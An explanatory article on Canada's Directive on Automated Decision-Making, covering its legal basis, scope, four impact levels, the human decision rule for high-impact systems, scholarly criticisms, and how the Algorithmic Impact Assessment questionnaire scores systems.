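# Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making: impact levels and required human decisions, 2019 to 2026

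## What the directive is, whom it binds and where it came from

The Directive on Automated Decision-Making is a rule that the government of Canada sets for its own departments. It applies when a department uses software to decide, or to help an official decide, something about a particular person or business, such as whether to admit a traveller or pay a benefit. Before using the system, the department must complete and publish a questionnaire called the Algorithmic Impact Assessment (AIA). The questionnaire score places the system at one of four impact levels, from Level I (little or no impact) to Level IV (very high impact). Safeguards increase with the level, and at Levels III and IV a human must make the final decision. The directive took effect on 1 April 2019, and the government revised it in 2023 and 2025.

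The directive comes from the Treasury Board, a committee of cabinet ministers that serves as the federal administration's management board. Its staff department, the Treasury Board Secretariat (TBS), writes the directive, maintains the questionnaire and oversees compliance.

### A binding rule that Parliament did not pass

The Treasury Board issued the directive under section 7 of the *Financial Administration Act* (1985), which gives the Board authority over general administrative policy in the federal public service. The Board also uses that authority to set rules on subjects such as security and official languages. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Foundation Framework for Treasury Board Policies* classifies policies, directives and standards as mandatory, and guidelines and tools as voluntary. Policies set out what deputy heads, the senior civil servants who run departments,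 have to achieve, and directives set out how the managers below them must do it. Departments must therefore follow the directive, but because it is not a statute, the Board can rewrite it without a vote in Parliament.

The assistant deputy minister in charge of the program that uses the system must ensure that the AIA, the public notices, the testing and the human involvement are in place. The deputy head answers for the department as a whole and must correct breaches and report significant ones to the Secretary of the Treasury Board.

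What happens to a department that ignores the rule? Section 7 of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, in its 2023 text, permits any measure that the Financial Administration Act allows and the Board finds appropriate. For examples it refers to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Framework for the Management of Compliance* (2010), which arranges the possible responses in four grades of severity:

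| Grade | For the institution | For the individual official |
|---|---|---|
| Suasion | Discussion, checks on control systems | Training, coaching |
| Consent | Commitment to training, more reporting | Reassignment, remarks in a performance appraisal |
| Counteraction | Conditions on funding | Reprimand, suspension, demotion |
| Restraint | Frozen funds, "receivership" | Dismissal |

The deputy head normally chooses the response, weighing the harm done, the department's history and whether anyone broke the rule on purpose. The Board considers stepping in when the breach is significant. TBS wrote this scale years before the directive and for all Treasury Board rules, so it contains no penalty designed for automated decisions. Every measure on it is between the centre of government and a department, or between an employer and an employee, so none offers anything to a person whose application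 was refused with the help of a non-compliant system. The directive requires the department to provide that person with whatever recourse already exists against the decision, but it creates no new appeal.

### Administrative decisions and the duty to be fair

Two definitions largely determine what the directive covers. An automated decision system is any technology that assists or replaces the judgment of human decision-makers, which TBS intends to include fixed rules and regression as well as neural networks. An administrative decision is one that an authorized official makes under powers from an Act of Parliament or the Crown's prerogative, and that affects someone's legal rights, privileges or interests. Examples include granting a permit, appointing someone to a public service job, approving a drug for sale and opening an investigation into a person's conduct.

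The phrase about rights, privileges and interests was nearly the same as the one Canadian courts had long used to identify when officials owe a person procedural fairness, the common-law duty to reach decisions through a fair and open process. Depending on the case, this duty can require officials to hear the person's side, be free of apparent bias and give reasons. By borrowing the courts' wording, TBS made the directive apply to roughly the same decisions as the duty.

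How much fairness officials owe depends on the case. The leading authority is the Supreme Court's 1999 judgment in *Baker v. Canada (Minister of Citizenship and Immigration)*. Mavis Baker, a Jamaican citizen, came to Canada as a visitor in 1981, worked illegally as a live-in domestic worker for 11 years and had four children there. Facing deportation, she asked to apply for permanent residence from inside the country on humanitarian and compassionate grounds. An immigration officer refused in a letter that gave no reasons.

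Justice L'Heureux-Dubé, writing for the majority, listed five factors that affect what fairness requires: the nature of the decision, the statutory scheme around it, its importance to the people affected, their legitimate expectations, and the agency's own choice of procedure. She stated that the more a decision matters to people's lives, the stricter the procedural protections they can demand. TBS included the same principle in the directive's glossary, which describes procedural fairness as rising or falling with the significance of a decision and its impact on rights and interests, and applied it to software through the four impact levels.

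They apply it somewhat more mechanically than the Court did. In Baker's case, the exceptional importance of the decision and the lack of an appeal called for stricter protection, but the officers' wide discretion and the exceptional nature of the relief called for less. The Court held that, despite the high stakes, Baker was not entitled to an oral hearing, since she had been able to put her full case in writing. She was entitled to written reasons, and the Court accepted a junior officer's notes as sufficient. She still won, because those notes gave an impression of bias and the decision paid too little attention to her children's interests.

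A court does this for one decision after it has been made, whereas a department completing an AIA does it in advance for every decision the system will be used for, and assigns one of four impact levels. The advantage is that the safeguards are in place before anyone applies, and nobody has to sue to get them. The disadvantage is that an applicant with unusually much to lose goes through the same procedure as everyone else. That applicant can still rely on the common-law duty, because the directive does not displace it. The directive's requirements on explanation, for instance, apply in addition to whatever the law already requires.

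### From immigration experiments to a government-wide rule

Federal departments were automating parts of their decisions before the directive existed. Immigration officials had been experimenting with automation since at least 2014, as Gill and Molnar (2018) documented in *Bots at the Gate*, a report from the Citizen Lab and the International Human Rights Program at the University of Toronto. VICE's *Experts warn of the creep of AI in Canada's immigration system* described one existing use, which was sorting cases into "simple" and "complex".

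TBS had started work on a policy in 2017. That October, it opened a draft white paper, *Responsible Artificial Intelligence in the Government of Canada* (2018), for comment in a public Google document. The paper raised the question of whether critical and non-critical programs needed equally rigorous governance, or whether government could sort them by risk and match the controls to the category. TBS promised a tool that would help departments judge how much automation suited a program, with guidance tied to a risk score. An early draft had a risk test in an appendix, but the drafters removed it in November 2017 because they thought it belonged in a directive.

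In the same paper, the drafters were wary of relying on a human in the loop. They wrote that officers would have to bring themselves to question a machine's apparent authority, and could do so only with enough information about the application and the reasoning behind the recommendation. They proposed that officers record why they had departed from a recommendation. TBS's 2021 edition of the directive, which preserves the original human decision rule, contains no such requirement.

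The directive was also drafted in public. Alex Benay, then the government's Chief Information Officer, told the House of Commons ethics committee (testimony on openparliament.ca) that his team was posting its drafts on GitHub and Google Docs and working with universities including MIT and Oxford. He said an impact assessment was needed because a chatbot that reports whether a skating rink is open poses less risk than automation at the border or in the immigration system. An early GCwiki entry on the proposed directive already had four impact levels, with requirements that scaled to them. In *Canada Treasury Board's Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, a November 2018 comment for the Cyberjustice Laboratory, Zhu welcomed the risk-based design because machines tend to reproduce unintended biases.

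*Bots at the Gate* pressed for stricter rules. It had appeared two months earlier, on 26 September 2018, so it did not start this work. Gill and Molnar saw immigration as a poor place to experiment because the people affected often have weak legal protection and little access to lawyers. According to CFJC Today's *Federal use of A.I. in visa applications could breach human rights*, they were also concerned about possible uses in humanitarian and compassionate applications, the kind Mavis Baker had made. They wanted a binding directive that covered existing systems as well as new ones, a freeze on new systems until the existing ones complied, and an independent body to oversee the whole field.

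Jane Philpott, President of the Treasury Board, launched the binding directive on 4 March 2019, and the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat (TBS) announced it in *Ensuring responsible use of artificial intelligence to improve government services for Canadians* (2019). It took effect on 1 April 2019 and gave departments until 1 April 2020 to comply. The directive did not impose a freeze, and it did not cover systems that departments had built or bought by April 2020. Oversight went to TBS, which wrote the directive, instead of an independent body.

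### Which systems the directive covers

TBS explains the present boundaries in the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*. A system falls under the directive only if it meets all five of these conditions:

- A department covered by the directive uses it.
- The department developed, procured or significantly modified it after 1 April 2020.
- It makes or supports decisions somewhere in an administrative decision-making process.
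- It replaces or assists human judgment.
- It is in production, or the department intends to deploy it.

The first condition covers about 97 federal institutions, the departments listed in three schedules of the Financial Administration Act. It does not cover provinces or private companies. The directive affects vendors only through their contracts, since a department that buys proprietary software must keep the government's right to access and test it.

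The date in the second condition exempts older systems only while they stay much the same. A system comes under the directive when a department upgrades its analytical capabilities, applies it to a different group of clients, or lends it to another department for a different service. Security patches and routine maintenance don't bring a system under the directive, and neither does retraining a model if its functioning doesn't change significantly.

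The third condition is the broadest. It covers full automation, where the system decides alone, and partial automation, even when an officer makes the final decision. A system that gives the officer a score, a recommendation or just a summary of the file has contributed to the outcome. The facts of *Baker* suggest why this matters. A senior officer made the decision in that case after a junior officer had summarized the file and made a recommendation. The Court looked for signs of bias in the junior officer's notes because the duty of impartiality extends to every officer with a role in the decision. Software that prepares a file has much the same role as that junior officer.

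It is harder to tell whether a system assists judgment, and the type of technology is not enough to decide. The directive covers software that triages applications by complexity using criteria the machine has defined. It does not cover triage by age and province of residence if legislation sets the rule and applying it takes no discretion. Generative AI that summarizes a client's information for an officer assessing eligibility is covered, but the same tool summarizing an unclassified news article for colleagues is not. Departments first decide for themselves whether a system is covered, with advice from their own lawyers and from TBS. The later dispute over Chinook, a processing tool that immigration officers use, showed that these decisions can be contentious.

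### Exclusions and exceptions

Some institutions fall outside the directive because of their own legislation. The most important is the Canada Revenue Agency, which collects federal taxes. The 2018 white paper used the agency as its example of automation by fixed rules, which came from legislation and regulation. Much of that work might fall outside the directive anyway, because it applies legislated criteria. The exclusion matters more for systems that come closer to making judgments, such as those that estimate the probability that a transaction is fraudulent. Any covered department using such a system would have to follow the directive.

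The directive also excludes the Canadian Armed Forces, although it covers the Department of National Defence. The 2023 text excludes Agents of Parliament, including the Auditor General and the Privacy Commissioner, but any of them can adopt the directive's requirements by agreement with TBS.

National security systems are exempt under the broader Policy on Service and Digital. TBS still asks departments that use them for administrative decisions to follow every requirement they can without harming national security. TBS notes in the guide that a department can sometimes publish even the AIA, because the questionnaire avoids sensitive information. TBS says its direction in this area is still evolving.

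Research and testing are out of scope because TBS does not want to burden researchers or discourage experiments. The exemption covers work on sample data and sandbox trials whose results never reach a real client's file. It ends once outputs contribute to decisions about real people, so a small pilot or beta test can be fully subject to the directive.

A department that is in scope but cannot meet a requirement may ask for an exception. It must identify the requirement, explain why it cannot comply, and get approval from the assistant deputy minister responsible for the project and from the department's chief information officer. The request then goes to the Government of Canada Enterprise Architecture Review Board. In the 2021 edition, the government's Chief Information Officer made the decision but had to consult that board first. The guide does not require anyone to publish the request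 or its outcome.

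## The four impact levels and the human decision rule of 2019

Appendix B of the directive describes four impact levels based on a decision's likely effects, regardless of the technology the department uses. These include effects on the rights, health or well-being of individuals or communities, the economic interests of people, organizations or communities, and the sustainability of an ecosystem. At higher levels, the expected impact is more severe, harder to undo and longer lasting.

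| Level | Likely impact | Can it be undone? | How long does it last? |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Little or none | Yes | Briefly |
| II | Moderate | Probably | A short time |
| III | High | Perhaps with difficulty | It is ongoing |
| IV | Very high | No | Permanently |

This wording comes from the edition that the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat (TBS) published in March 2021. By then, TBS had amended the directive once. Bitar, Hall and Deshaies, who belonged to the TBS team in charge of the directive, write in *Treasury Board Directive on Automated Decision-Making 3rd Review* that those amendments mainly clarified and reinforced existing requirements, updated references to other policies, and strengthened transparency and quality assurance. They mention no change to human involvement, so the 2019 rule on that subject was probably the same in substance. Any differences in the original were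 most likely in the requirements for notice, explanation and peer review.

TBS had considered defining the levels partly by the harm that a wrong decision could cause. *How should I implement an Automated Decision System?*, an undated Government of Canada guide based on a draft of the directive, used this definition, and the harm ranged from minimal at Level I to catastrophic at Level IV. The adopted descriptions refer instead to the impact of the decision itself, right or wrong. Even a correct refusal can leave a family without income. Under the adopted wording, a department therefore cannot argue that a decision is low-impact merely because its software rarely makes mistakes.

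The descriptions are still loose. Each describes what a decision will "likely" do and what its impacts will "often" be like, and TBS set no amounts or time limits. Severity, reversibility and duration can also point to different levels. If a department suspends someone's income support for three weeks and then pays the arrears, the suspension is short and has been reversed, but the person may have lost an apartment in the meantime. Appendix B contains no rule for such a case. In practice, the questionnaire score determines the level.

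### What the rule requires of humans

Section 6.3.9 of the 2021 edition requires the responsible assistant deputy minister to ensure that a system "allows for human intervention, when appropriate". The section refers to Appendix C, which sets one rule for Levels I and II and another for Levels III and IV. Without the appendix, the section would leave almost everything to the department.

At Levels I and II, decisions "may be rendered without direct human involvement". A department can still have officers make these decisions, but no official has to look at a particular person's file before the system refuses the application. People remain involved indirectly. They choose the software and its rules, and at every level the department has to monitor the outcomes on a schedule.

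Bitar and colleagues point out that the directive lets people challenge a decision afterwards but gives them no way to opt out of automation beforehand. They contrast this with Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, which gives people a right not to be subject to fully automated decisions with significant legal effects. That right has exceptions, such as when the person has consented. It depends on how the decision affects that person, whereas Canada's human decision rule depends on the impact level of the whole system.

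At Levels III and IV, the department has to meet two conditions. There must be "specific human intervention points during the decision-making process", and a human must make the final decision. A department could easily meet one condition and fail the other:

- The software reads the file, scores the applicant and drafts a refusal, and an officer sees the case for the first time when it is time to sign. A human has made the final decision, but nobody could intervene earlier.
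- Officers check the facts that the software has extracted and correct them where necessary, and then the software issues the result. There was an intervention point, but no human made the final decision.

The conditions address different problems. An officer who sees a case only at the end depends on what the software passes along, and may not be able to tell that it misread a document earlier. Intervention points give staff a chance to catch such errors before later steps rely on them. The requirement for a human final decision makes an identifiable official answerable for the result. If signing at the end also counted as the intervention point, the clause on intervention points would add nothing. Bitar and colleagues also read the rule as having two parts, since they describe humans who oversee the process and make the final decision.

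Reviewing a decision is also different from making one. In its later guide on the directive's scope, the Government of Canada lists a case where the system makes the final decision and an officer reviews it. It separately lists a case where the system makes an intermediate finding and an officer decides. The directive covers both, but only the second would satisfy the human decision rule at Level III.

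TBS did not define "final." The more natural reading is that a human must make the decision that the department sends to the applicant. A department could argue instead that its software may refuse people if it offers them reconsideration by an officer, whose decision would be the final one. That reading would make the rule almost pointless, because most people who never asked for reconsideration would have had only a machine's decision.

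The rule applies to approvals as well as refusals, so a Level III system may not grant an application on its own.

### Why the step from Level II to Level III matters most

The directive permits full automation at Levels I and II and forbids it at Levels III and IV. A department whose system moves from Level I to Level II has to find an expert reviewer, post a notice and explain its refusals. A move from Level III to Level IV requires more expert review, more training and Treasury Board approval.

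The boundary between Levels II and III determines how much staff time a department can save by automating. Two systems with nearly the same score can fall on opposite sides of it, and one will need an officer for every case while the other needs none. Departments fill in the questionnaire themselves, and those that automate to save staff time have a reason to prefer answers that keep a system at Level II.

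The human decision rule might have been a late addition. The Government of Canada's draft guide has checklists for peer review, training, notice, explanation, backup plans and approval at each level, but no requirement for a human in the loop. Alternatively, whoever wrote the guide may simply have left the rule out.

### The other safeguards

Appendix C raises the other requirements more gradually. In the 2021 edition they were as follows:

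| Safeguard | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peer review | None | At least one expert, or published specifications | Same as Level II | At least two experts, or published specifications |
| Notice | None | Plain-language notice in all service channels | Also a public description of the system | Same as Level III |
| Explanation | General, for common results | Individual, with every denial | Same as Level II | Same as Level II |
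| Training | None | Documentation | Documentation and courses | Documentation, recurring courses and a way to verify completion |
| Backup plan | None | None | Required | Required |
| Approval to operate | None | None | Deputy head | Treasury Board |

The public description at Levels III and IV must explain how the system's components work and how the system supports the decision. It must also give the results of any reviews or audits and describe the training data. For peer review, a department can choose among academics, researchers from non-governmental organizations, contractors and government experts. At Level IV, the government experts must come from the National Research Council, Statistics Canada or the Communications Security Establishment, the federal signals intelligence and cybersecurity agency. A department can instead publish the system's specifications in a peer-reviewed journal.

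The adopted text has weaker approval requirements than the draft. The draft guide would have sent every system at Level II or above to the Enterprise Architecture Review Board, a central government body, and also required specific authority from the Treasury Board at Level IV. Under the 2021 edition, Level II systems need no special approval, Level III systems need approval from the head of the department that wants to use them, and only Level IV systems need approval from outside that department.

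The draft was also more lenient in one respect, as it required no explanation for a recommendation at Level II. It had separate explanation rules for systems that recommend and systems that decide, whereas the 2021 edition has one rule for both. The single rule matters at Levels III and IV, because the human decision rule there allows software only to recommend.

### One benefit system at two levels

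Suppose a department pays a temporary benefit to people who have cut their working hours to care for a sick relative. Its software reads the claim form and a doctor's letter, assesses whether the relative needs substantial care, and calculates the payment. The department receives 1,000 claims a week.

At Level II, the software can do all of this and send out the result. Suppose it misreads a doctor's letter and refuses a claimant named Nora without any official having seen her claim. She could have learned from a notice that the department uses an automated system, and her refusal comes with an explanation. If the program offers reconsideration, she can ask for it, and that may be the first time a person reads the letter. Staff need documentation on how the software works, and the department has either had at least one expert review the software or published its specifications. The program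 did not need its deputy head's approval to start using the software.

If the questionnaire puts the same software at Level III, perhaps because most claimants depend on the benefit as their main income, the software can no longer send out any result. The department has to choose its intervention points. A sensible one would be just after the software has read the doctor's letter, when an officer could check its reading against the letter and correct any mistake. An officer then decides the claim, with the software's recommendation on the screen. If this takes 12 minutes per claim, 1,000 claims a week take 200 hours, which is the work of five or six full-time employees, who have to complete training courses. The department also needs a backup plan for days when the software is unavailable, and the deputy head must approve the system.

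For Nora, the main change is that someone might notice the mistake before the department refuses her claim. She can also read a public description of the system. The explanation she receives and her options for recourse stay the same, and she gains no right to speak to the officer.

If the department gives its officers two minutes per claim instead of twelve, the work takes about 33 hours a week, less than one full-time job. An officer with two minutes may well not open the doctor's letter. The department still follows the wording of the rule as long as the process has its intervention points and an officer makes the final decision.

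### What the rule left undefined

The 2021 edition sets no minimum time per case and no limit on how many cases an officer may handle. Such limits would be hard to set centrally because a fishing licence and a disability claim need different amounts of attention. TBS could have required each department to set and publish its own standard, but did not.

The edition also does not list what the officer must be able to see. The officer might have the whole file, the software's reasons and a measure of its confidence, or only a score. The white paper warned that officers need enough information to question a machine, but the rule did not make this a condition.

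TBS dealt with competence more fully. Section 6.3.5 requires enough training for employees to "review, explain and oversee" the system's operations. The training requirements rise with the level, but a department needs a way to verify completion only at Level IV. The training covers the design, function and implementation of the software, and an officer could understand these well but know little about caring for a sick relative or the law on the benefit. The final decision-maker presumably must have legal authority to decide, because the directive defines an administrative decision as one made by an authorized official, but it sets no such qualification for the people at the intervention points.

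The rule implies that officers can disagree with the software, since someone who could only confirm its result would not be making a decision. In practice, their freedom to disagree depends on the workplace. An officer has a reason to go along with the recommendation if their manager expects quick agreement, or if they have to write a justification only when they depart from it. The 2021 edition doesn't protect officers who override the system. It requires departments to document the system's decisions, but not to count overrides, so a department could comply without knowing whether its officers ever disagree.

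It was also unclear which systems needed any intervention points. The 2021 edition applied to systems used "to recommend or make" a decision. Bitar and colleagues report that the word "recommend" confused people because it seemed to exclude software that influenced a decision less directly, for example by recognizing text in a client's documents. TBS had meant to include such software, which is where the error in Nora's case occurred.

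### Scassa's objections

Teresa Scassa, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, examined the directive in *Administrative Law and the Governance of Automated Decision Making* (*UBC Law Review*, 2021). Paul Daly, another Canadian administrative law scholar, drew on her analysis and added his own criticisms in *Accountable Automated Decision-making* (Administrative Law Matters, 2023).

According to Daly, one of Scassa's objections is that the directive does not anticipate problems of sub-delegation. When Parliament gives an official the power to decide something, the official generally cannot hand that power to someone else unless a statute allows it. If software refuses Nora's claim at Level II, it is unclear who has used the official's power. Some legislatures have already addressed this, and Daly cites provisions in Canada's immigration statute and in British social security law. Where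 they have not, a court may find that there was no decision. In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), a majority of an Australian appeal court held that a computer-generated letter was not a decision because nobody had gone through a mental process of reaching a conclusion.

The wording of the directive supports Scassa here. The directive defines an administrative decision as one made by an authorized official, yet it allows decisions without direct human involvement at Levels I and II, and it does not explain how both can be true. The Treasury Board could not have solved this problem in a directive, because an internal policy cannot give officials a power that a statute withholds. The directive does require departments to consult their lawyers from the concept stage, so the gap is smaller than it looks if the lawyer is careful enough to raise the question.

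Scassa also objects that the directive has no general requirement for human decision-making below the higher levels. This is correct, and TBS intended it. A human decision on every routine permit would take staff time that difficult cases need more. The objection is stronger where a decision calls for moral or professional judgment but is assigned a low impact level. Daly's example is Robodebt, an Australian scheme that used automated calculations to demand repayments from welfare recipients, many of whom did not owe the money. He argues that it might not have counted as high-impact under the directive because the decisions were reversible.

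Appendix B doesn't quite support Daly on this. It describes Level III decisions as having high impacts, and adds that these impacts "can be difficult to reverse". Severity is therefore the main criterion, and difficulty of reversal is a typical feature. A department could have placed a scheme like Robodebt at Level III because of its effects on people's finances and health, even though the government could repay the money. Whether a department would have done so depends on the questionnaire.

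Daly's criticisms of the explanation and notice requirements are easier to confirm. From Level II upward, the directive guarantees an individual explanation only when the department denies something or takes other regulatory action, so a biased approval can go unexplained. For example, a company that loses business because the government wrongly licensed a competitor is not guaranteed an explanation. Under the notice requirement, the department only has to tell people that it uses automation. The requirement does not give them the meaningful opportunity to respond that fairness can require, although they can still claim that opportunity under the common law.

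Departments must follow the directive, and the Treasury Board's compliance framework applies to breaches, so Daly is less convincing when he calls the directive non-binding and says it provides no sanctions. Still, according to Bitar and colleagues, TBS had not disciplined anyone under the directive by the third review.

The most direct objection to the human decision rule concerns automation bias, the tendency to treat a computer's output as objective or neutral. Scassa points out, and Daly repeats, that the directive does not address it. The 2021 edition requires departments to test their data for unintended bias but has no equivalent test for officers who defer to the software. Training might help, though the directive doesn't require it to cover automation bias. Bitar and colleagues acknowledged that automation bias may interfere with human oversight in high-impact cases. If it does,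 requiring humans at Level II as well would not help much, because those officers could also defer to the software. Later sections include court cases and experiments on how often people defer in this way.

Daly, citing Scassa, credits the peer review requirement with trying to find bias in the system itself. But the requirement had weaknesses in the 2021 edition. TBS had not specified when the review should take place, and departments had to publish the results only for systems at Levels III and IV, as part of the public description of the system. The experts had to review the automated decision system. They could also ask how officers would use its recommendations, but the directive did not require them to.

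## How the Algorithmic Impact Assessment sets the level

The AIA turns a department's answers into points, and the total determines the impact level. In the current version, 65 questions about risk produce the raw impact score and 41 questions about safeguards produce the mitigation score. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, a web page that explains the method, divides the risk questions into six areas:

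| Risk area | What the questions cover | Questions | Maximum points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project | Reasons for automating, effects on disadvantaged groups, need for new legal authority | 10 | 22 |
| System | Capabilities, who built and configured it, who is accountable for it | 9 | 17 |
| Algorithm | Whether it can explain its outputs, whether it keeps learning, its use of protected characteristics | 9 | 15 |
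| Decision | The kind of decision | 1 | 8 |
| Impact | Effects on rights, equality, health, economic interests and ecosystems, and how lasting they are | 20 | 52 |
| Data | Personal information, security classification, bias and accuracy | 16 | 55 |
| Total | | 65 | 169 |

The scored questions have fixed answers, each with a weight. The weights are public because TBS develops the tool as open-source software. According to the Government of Canada's notes for programmers, the last number in an answer's code is its weight, so a "Yes" coded "item1-3" adds three points and a "No" coded "item2-0" adds none. Departments also write explanations, such as why they expect an effect to be small, but these add no points.

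The mitigation questions cover consultations, data quality, procedural fairness and privacy. In October 2025 they were worth up to 75 points, including 10 for consultations. By May 2026 the maximum was 77.

### From points to a level

The calculation has four steps:

1. Add up the points from the risk questions to get the raw impact score.
2. Add up the points from the mitigation questions to get the mitigation score.
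3. If the mitigation score is at least 80% of its maximum, deduct 15% from the raw impact score. Otherwise, deduct nothing. The result is the current score.
4. Divide the current score by 169. A result of 0–25% means Level I, 26–50% Level II, 51–75% Level III and 76–100% Level IV.

With a maximum of 77, the 80% threshold is 61.6, so a department needs 62 mitigation points to get the deduction.

The bands in step 4 leave small gaps. A score of 85 is 50.3% of 169, which is more than 50% but less than 51%. An issue that someone posted on GitHub, where TBS develops the tool, suggests how the software treats such scores. It dates from a time when the maximum was 126, and gives Level I as 0–31 points and Level II as 32–63. Since 32 points is 25.4%, the tool apparently doesn't round to the nearest whole percentage, and a score just over 25% already counts as Level II. If the same rule still applies,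 the boundaries are as follows:

| Level | Current score out of 126 (earlier version) | Current score out of 169 | Raw scores out of 169 that the deduction moves down one level |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | 0–31 | 0–42 | None |
| II | 32–63 | 43–84 | 43–49 |
| III | 64–94 | 85–126 | 85–99 |
| IV | 95–126 | 127–169 | 127–149 |

Suppose the benefit system that refused Nora's claim in the earlier example has a raw impact score of 95. That is 56% of 169, which puts the system at Level III, so an officer has to make every final decision. If the department also has 62 mitigation points, it deducts 15% of 95, or 14.25 points. The current score is then 80.75, or 48% of 169, which puts the system at Level II. An officer no longer has to make the final decision, so the software can refuse Nora's claim without an officer seeing it.

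With 61 mitigation points, the department would get no deduction. With one more point, perhaps for a better log of software changes, its officers would no longer have to decide 1,000 claims a week. Of the 42 whole-number raw scores in Level III, the deduction moves the lowest 15 to Level II.

### Can safeguards lower the level?

On the same page, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat states that implementing the measures required at each level "does not alter the impact level assigned to a project". This is compatible with the deduction up to a point, despite the apparent contradiction. The statement concerns requirements that follow from the level, such as peer review. A Level III project does not drop to Level II because the department arranges its peer review. The mitigation questions are part of the earlier calculation that produces the level.

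A department can change a system's level by completing a new AIA, and TBS already expects it to complete the AIA twice before launch. If the first AIA puts the system at Level III with 55 mitigation points, the department can add safeguards worth seven points and may get Level II the second time, even though the decisions and the people affected are the same.

Departments earn some of those points for things that the directive already requires. Employment and Social Development Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for a system that sorts employment insurance files show the weights in version 0.10.0 of the questionnaire, which TBS released in March 2023. The department earned two points for having a process to test data for bias and two for having a recourse process, both of which the directive requires at every level. It earned two more because staff could override the system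 and one for logging overrides. An optional power to override the software can therefore help a department reach the threshold at which it no longer needs a human to make the decision.

There is a reasonable case for the deduction. A department that tests its data, keeps good records and consults the people affected is less likely to make serious mistakes, and the prospect of a lower level gives it a reason to do these things. The threshold is also fairly demanding. The employment insurance system scored 29 of 46 mitigation points, or 63%, and would have needed 37 for the deduction.

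Still, Appendix B of the directive defines the levels by the impact of the decision, and better record-keeping doesn't make losing a benefit less serious for the person who loses it. The deduction also lets one safeguard replace another with a different purpose. A privacy assessment that can prevent a data leak won't reveal that the software has misread a doctor's letter. TBS could have kept the incentive while protecting the human decision rule, for example by using the raw impact score for that rule and the current score for the other requirements.

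### What the points measure

The impact and decision questions together are worth 60 points. A system that scored all 60 and no points elsewhere would have a score of 36%, which is only Level II. The formula uses only the total, so no single answer can place a system at Level III, however severe the effect it describes.

Such a system is unlikely to exist, because one that makes severe and lasting decisions about people would almost certainly use personal information and score points in other areas too. It would need 25 of the remaining 109 points to reach Level III. But a simple, well-documented system that uses few sources of data could fall short, because simplicity lowers its score even when its decisions are harsh.

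Data questions are worth up to 55 points, slightly more than the impact questions. In the employment insurance assessment, 18 of the 30 risk points came from data and nine from impact. The system got four points for using several sources of data, another four for connecting to other IT systems, and only one for involving decisions about social assistance.

Combining data from several sources creates more opportunities for error, and personal information can leak, but these risks differ from the one that Appendix B describes. An earlier edition of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* distinguished the levels by reversibility and duration. The current edition adds the context in which the system operates and the risk of its data, which describes the scoring more accurately. Counting these factors also weakens the link between a system's level and human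 oversight, because a human decision-maker may be valuable when a decision is severe but is not an obvious remedy for a system that connects to too many databases.

### Who answers the questions, and when

Departments score their own systems. TBS recommends a team with expertise in services, business processes, data and system design, and warns departments to be ready to provide documentary evidence on request. Benoit Deshaies, a member of the TBS team in charge of the AIA, told Kate Kaye of the World Privacy Forum, a privacy research group, that departments do not have to work with his team. But he thought assessments were better when they did, Kaye reports in *How Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment Process and Algorithm Has Evolved* (2024). Early assessments often came from IT departments, and he suggested that technical experts without a background in law or human rights might be poorly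 equipped to complete them.

The online tool shows the score while the user is still answering. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment* page, which hosts version 0.10.0, states that answers stay on the user's own computer and that the tool can be used as often as needed. A team can therefore compare designs, and might find, for example, that dropping an unnecessary data source would lower the risk. It can also change its answers until it gets the level it wants, and nobody outside the department would see the earlier attempts.

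TBS tells departments to choose the lowest-scoring option when they don't know an answer. This is cautious for mitigation questions, because a department that isn't sure whether it has a safeguard gets no credit for one. But it can understate risk, because an unknown risk scores the same as no risk. A department that buys commercial software and cannot find out how explainable its results are would answer as if they were easy to explain. Requiring the highest-scoring option for risk questions would have given departments a reason to find out.

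TBS partly deals with this by having departments complete the AIA twice. They complete it at the start of the design phase, to find out which requirements they must meet, and again before the system goes into production, to check that their answers describe what they built. They publish the second version as the final result.

The level can change between the design-stage assessment and the one before launch. Suppose a department using version 0.10.0 did not yet know at the design stage whether its system would combine several sources of data or connect to other IT systems. It answered no to both questions and scored 60 out of 126, or 48%, which is Level II. If the finished system does both, the score rises to 68, or 54%, which is Level III. The department then learns shortly before launch that officers must make the final decisions, perhaps after it has designed the service and set the budget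 without them.

Mitigation scores can change too. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's consultation draft for the current questionnaire, *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2024), has two versions of many questions, one about what a department will do and one about what it has done. A department can therefore answer based on its plans at the design stage. The second AIA should show whether the department carried them out, if it answers candidly.

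After launch, the department must review and update the AIA on a schedule, and whenever the system's functions or scope change. TBS lets departments choose how often to schedule reviews, but suggests more frequent ones for systems that handle many cases or are at Level III or IV.

Peer review provides some outside control. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Complete the review checklist* asks reviewers whether the department answered every question accurately, whether its documents support the answers, and whether any discrepancies point to a different impact level. This is a good check, but Level I systems don't need peer review, so if a department wrongly places its system at Level I, no outside expert has to look at the score.

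The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *3rd Review of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2022) reports similar concerns among the people TBS consulted. They wanted to know how the answers would be evaluated, and some saw a need for external oversight to make sure that departments dealt with the risks they had identified. TBS listed AIA scoring among the issues it would consider in future reviews.

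### How the questionnaire grew

The first prototype, the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment (Archived)*, had around 57 questions and gave separate scores for five criteria: impact on individuals and entities, impact on government institutions, data management, procedural fairness, and complexity. Readers could therefore see whether a system scored badly because of its effects on people or because it was complicated. Later versions combine these concerns into a single raw impact score, although the published answers still show where the points came from.

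TBS then expanded the questionnaire in stages. The ADR Association's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* reproduces a TBS description of a version with 48 risk and 33 mitigation questions. Version 0.10.0, which followed the third review, had 51 risk and 34 mitigation questions, with maximum scores of 126 and 46. TBS consulted on the next changes from 19 November 2024 to 8 January 2025, according to its *Consultations on the 4th Review* (2024). Those changes led to the current 65 risk and 41 mitigation questions. TBS kept the previous version available until the end of 2025 to ease the transition.

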